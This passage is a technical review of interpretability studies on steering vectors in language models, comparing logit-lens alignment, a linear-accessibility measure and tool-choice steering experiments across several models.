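To trace that response, the researchers added the vector at different points inside the block. Adding it just before the feed-forward part, which skips attention, kept more than half of the gain. The rest came through the values of one attention head, the vectors that the head copies between positions. A head's attention weights sum to one, so if the same vector is present at every position, the head passes on the same amount of it wherever it attends. The vector therefore reached the feed-forward part as a constant shift and barely affected where the model attended. Besides "To", the vector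 promoted words about the process of solving, such as "calculations" in place of "solution", as well as newlines and the markers that begin Python comments. In Llama, skipping attention kept about 70% of the gain, and no single head accounted for the rest.

Sinii and colleagues measured how each vector shifted later states and found that the shifts from early-layer vectors changed direction as they passed through the model. One layer after a vector was added, the shifts at different tokens pointed nearly the same way, with an average cosine of at least 0.8 to their mean. For the earliest vectors in Qwen, this average cosine fell to about 0.3 before rising near the output. The shifts were nearly perpendicular to the vectors trained for the later layers they passed through.

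Vectors from all the earlier layers of Qwen caused similar average shifts in the final state, with cosines of at least 0.75 to one another. These shifts had a cosine of only about 0.21 to the last-layer vector, so the earlier vectors were not simply promoting "To" indirectly. For an early vector, comparing this average shift with the unembedding is more informative than comparing the vector itself, because the shift includes everything the later layers did in response.

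A vector can also fail because of where it is added. Qwen's vectors for layers 23 and 24 reached only about 21%, while the one for layer 25 reached 38%. The shortfall disappeared when the researchers trained the layer 24 vector just after the normalisation at the start of layer 25, because that normalisation had been limiting the vector's effect.

### Predicting which concepts a vector can steer

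In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) tested whether alignment predicts steering across many concepts. The main experiment used 24 sets of prompts, each with two possible one-token answers and about 22 prompts per answer. For each set, Billa subtracted the average state for one answer from the average for the other (the target), added the difference to the states of prompts with the non-target answer, and measured how much the target token's probability rose.

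Billa passed each direction through the final normalisation and the unembedding to get its score for the target token. In three models, this score had a rank correlation of 0.73 to 0.84 with the rise in that token's probability under steering. This is good evidence that the alignment carries information about steering. But a rank correlation only compares concepts with one another, so it doesn't show that the alignment gives the right size, or even the right sign, of the effect for any one concept.

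The score also doesn't depend on the direction's length. Normalising a vector divides it by its own size, so $d$ and $2d$ get the same score, although adding $2d$ moves the logits further. Billa justifies the score by treating the output step as approximately linear, but normalising a sum doesn't give the same result as normalising two vectors separately and adding them. Dividing by the scale of the state instead would avoid this problem.

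Another measure predicted steering better, with correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 across five models. Billa calls it $A_{\text{lin}}$, for linear accuracy, and it describes the model's states and not the direction. It is the share of prompts on which the logit lens puts the correct answer first:

$$A_{\text{lin}}(\ell) = \frac{1}{N}\,\#\left\{\, i : \arg\max_t \; u_t \cdot \text{norm}\!\left(h_\ell^{(i)}\right) = t_i \right\}$$

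Here $h_\ell^{(i)}$ is the state for prompt $i$ after layer $\ell$, and $t_i$ is the correct answer. If the lens ranks $t_i$ first on 30 of 44 prompts, $A_{\text{lin}}$ is 0.68. Billa's Linear Accessibility Profile combines this measure with a small trained network's accuracy on the same task and the model's sensitivity to random disturbances.

The profile leads to three predictions. If the trained network can't recover the answer from a layer, no steering method should work there. If the network can recover it but the logit lens can't, a difference of means should fail, though other methods might succeed. If the logit lens can recover it, a difference of means should work. In Gemma-2-2B, steering at the layer with the highest $A_{\text{lin}}$ came within 0.3% of the best possible result for four of five broader concepts, such as arithmetic and sequences. For geography, $A_{\text{lin}}$ was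 highest at layer 25, but steering there achieved only 0.1% of the possible effect, and the best layer was 22.

Some of the correlation across concepts comes from a floor effect. Almost all concepts with an $A_{\text{lin}}$ near zero also have a steering effect near zero, which raises the correlation regardless of how well the measure works for other concepts. Among concepts with an $A_{\text{lin}}$ above 0.1, the correlation fell to about 0.5 in Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-2-2B. It stayed between 0.84 and 0.93 in three other models, although only 13 or 14 concepts were left in two of them. The five broader concepts, which differ in prompt format and number of possible answers, gave a correlation of 0.18. Billa regards those differences as confounds and designed the 24 sets to avoid them, but the concepts that people want to steer will usually differ in the same ways.

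Two concepts had a reasonable $A_{\text{lin}}$ and still barely responded. For parity, meaning whether a number is odd or even, the value was 0.27, but the target's probability rose by only 0.003. The direction's own token list explains why: "odd" ranked 13,440th. Here the alignment gave a warning that $A_{\text{lin}}$ missed. (Billa's introduction lists parity at 0.02 and doesn't explain the difference.)

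For gender, the value was 0.50 and the direction aligned with "she", yet the probability of "she" rose by only 0.012. Billa attributes this to "she" already having a probability of about 0.4, which left little room for improvement. I don't find this convincing, because probabilities respond most to a change in the logit when they are near 0.5. Going from 0.400 to 0.412 takes a change of only 0.05 in the log odds, and raising the log odds by 1 would have taken the probability to 0.64. The explanation could still be right if 0.4 is an average over prompts where "she" was almost certain and others where it was almost impossible. Otherwise, something must have stopped the direction from changing the odds much.

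Reporting logits would settle this and show large effects on rare tokens, whose probabilities barely change. All the main tests also use single-token answers. Billa suggests applying $A_{\text{lin}}$ at each step of a longer answer, or only to its first token, but leaves a systematic test to future work.

One can measure the effects of SAE features directly before choosing which to use. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) gave each feature an input score for how well it captures patterns in the text the model reads, and an output score based on whether amplifying it makes the top tokens in its logit-lens list more prominent in the model's predictions. Few features scored high on both. Discarding features with low output scores made steering two to three times as effective. Readable token lists are therefore useful for finding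 candidate features, but a short run of the model is a better way to choose among them.

### Steering a choice between tools

Wu and colleagues compared a steering direction with the unembedding at many depths. They gave models a list of 15 tools and a request, and started the answer so that the tool's name came next. For each tool, they averaged the states at the last token of two example requests. They used the difference between two tools' averages as the steering direction and added it once, just before the model wrote the name. Adding it at the last layer switched the model to the target tool in 56% to 78% of the 210 ordered pairs, depending on the model. Random vectors of the same length switched at most three pairs at any tested layer.

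The steering direction was compared with an output direction built from the unembedding vectors of the first tokens of the two tool names. Their average cosine was 0.12 to 0.24 in instruction-tuned models, against 0.011 to 0.015 for random vectors. Random vectors are the right baseline because the tool names fixed the tokens in advance. The alignment is far above chance, but it accounts for only about 1% to 6% of the steering direction's squared length.

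At the last layer, switching the model's choice of tool depends on the small part of the direction that lies along the target tool's output vector. In Qwen 3 4B, adding the full direction switched the choice in 93% of 30 pairs, and removing this part reduced that to zero. This part alone, scaled to the length of the full direction, switched 100%. In Gemma 3 4B, 17% of pairs still switched after the removal. Those switches may come from lowering the logits of competing tools, because in a separate run, removing the parts along all 15 tools' output vectors left no switches in any of the three models.

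Steering works better when the vector lowers the source tool's name as well as raising the target's. In Qwen 3 4B at layer 32, a vector that raised the target's first token and lowered the source's switched 78% of pairs, while one that only raised the target's switched 54%. Reading only the top of the steering direction's token list would therefore miss part of how it works.

In earlier layers, the steering direction did better than the output direction. The table shows the percentage of pairs that switched when both directions had the same length. The figures for the output direction leave out seven of the 100 pairs because their tool names share a first token. Layer numbers start at 0.

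| Model | Layer | Steering direction | Output direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B (34 layers) | 17 | 0 | 1 |
| | 22 | 41 | 20 |
| | 27 | 45 | 70 |
| | 33 | 44 | 71 |
| Qwen 3 4B (36 layers) | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| | 23 | 46 | 0 |
| | 28 | 59 | 36 |
| | 35 | 67 | 78 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) | 16 | 15 | 1 |
| | 20 | 26 | 9 |
| | 25 | 44 | 73 |
| | 31 | 53 | 73 |

Removing the output-aligned part also made little difference in the middle of the network. After Wu and colleagues removed the parts along all 15 tools' output vectors, the steering direction kept 92% to 100% of its switches at the layers where it had its largest advantage. They chose these layers using the evaluation requests, but the steering direction also beat the output direction at these layers on other requests.

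They also checked whether the model uses the direction in its own computation. They took two requests for different tools and copied the difference between their states from one run into the other. Copying only the part along the steering direction changed the gap between the two tools' logits 30% to 84% as much as copying the whole difference did. The direction is therefore part of how the model represents the choice, but not all of it.

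Adding a vector once at the last layer changes the scores for only one token, and the model then writes the rest from a prompt that the vector did not affect. Four of the 15 tool names begin with "get", including "get_weather" and "get_news". If someone steers a weather request towards the news tool, the model still writes "get" and then completes it as "get_weather".

This makes 45 of the 210 pairs unreachable. Steering can't switch from one "get" tool to another, which rules out 12 pairs. For each of the 11 other tools, steering towards any of the four "get" tools produces the same continuation, so at most one of the four can succeed, which rules out another 33. Across the eight models, steering switched the tool in 72% to 99% of the remaining 165 pairs. In a test on real programming interfaces, where three tools in each subject area shared a first token, steering Gemma 3 4B produced the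 right first token in all 30 pairs but the right tool in only 37% of them.

### Steering without output alignment

The middle-layer results are hard to reconcile with Billa's account. Billa argues that a difference of means fails where the model represents a concept in a form that doesn't align with the unembedding, but Wu and colleagues removed nearly all such alignment and the steering still worked.

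Their logit-lens results sharpen the conflict. At layers 23 and 28 of the base version of Qwen 3 4B, the lens identified the right tool on 30% and 28% of requests, no better than guessing, which would give about 29%. Steering the instruction-tuned version at the same layers switched 46% and 59% of pairs. The two experiments used different versions of the model and different requests, so the comparison is imperfect, but it is close to the case where Billa's account predicts that steering will fail.

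The two studies disagree partly over which layers count as the middle. Billa's clearest failures were at the exact midpoint, such as layer 13 of 26 in Gemma-2-2B, where steering had no effect on a completion about London. Wu and colleagues also found no effect 45% of the way through Gemma 3 4B or 54% of the way through Qwen 3 4B. Their successes in these models began slightly later, at 55% and 63% respectively. Llama 3.1 8B was the only model in which they found an effect near the midpoint, where the direction switched about half of the pairs. The studies therefore conflict mainly over the layers just past the midpoint, where Billa's logit-lens accuracy was still zero.

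Billa's own refusal example also fits the account poorly. A refusal direction worked at the middle layer of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, and Billa attributes this to how well it separated the two sets of prompts, with a score of 0.988. But for the factual concepts, a trained probe classified the states with over 93% accuracy at every layer, and steering in the early layers still did nothing. Good separation alone therefore can't explain why the refusal direction worked.

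The two sets of results fit together better if the alignment that matters is measured after the later layers have transformed the direction. This is the depth-corrected score $w_t \cdot Jv$, where $J$ is the Jacobian of the later layers. Near the output, the score is close to $w_t \cdot v$, which would explain Billa's correlation. In the middle of the network, $v$ can be perpendicular to every tool name's output vector while $Jv$ points strongly along one of them.

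This also limits what the removal experiment shows. It rules out the direct path from the steering direction to the tool's name, but the direction may still work entirely by raising the name's first token after later layers transform the direction. Computing $w_t \cdot Jv$ for the tool names on the same requests would test this. If those values predicted which pairs switch, output alignment would still explain the steering, provided it is measured at the end of the network rather than where the vector is added.
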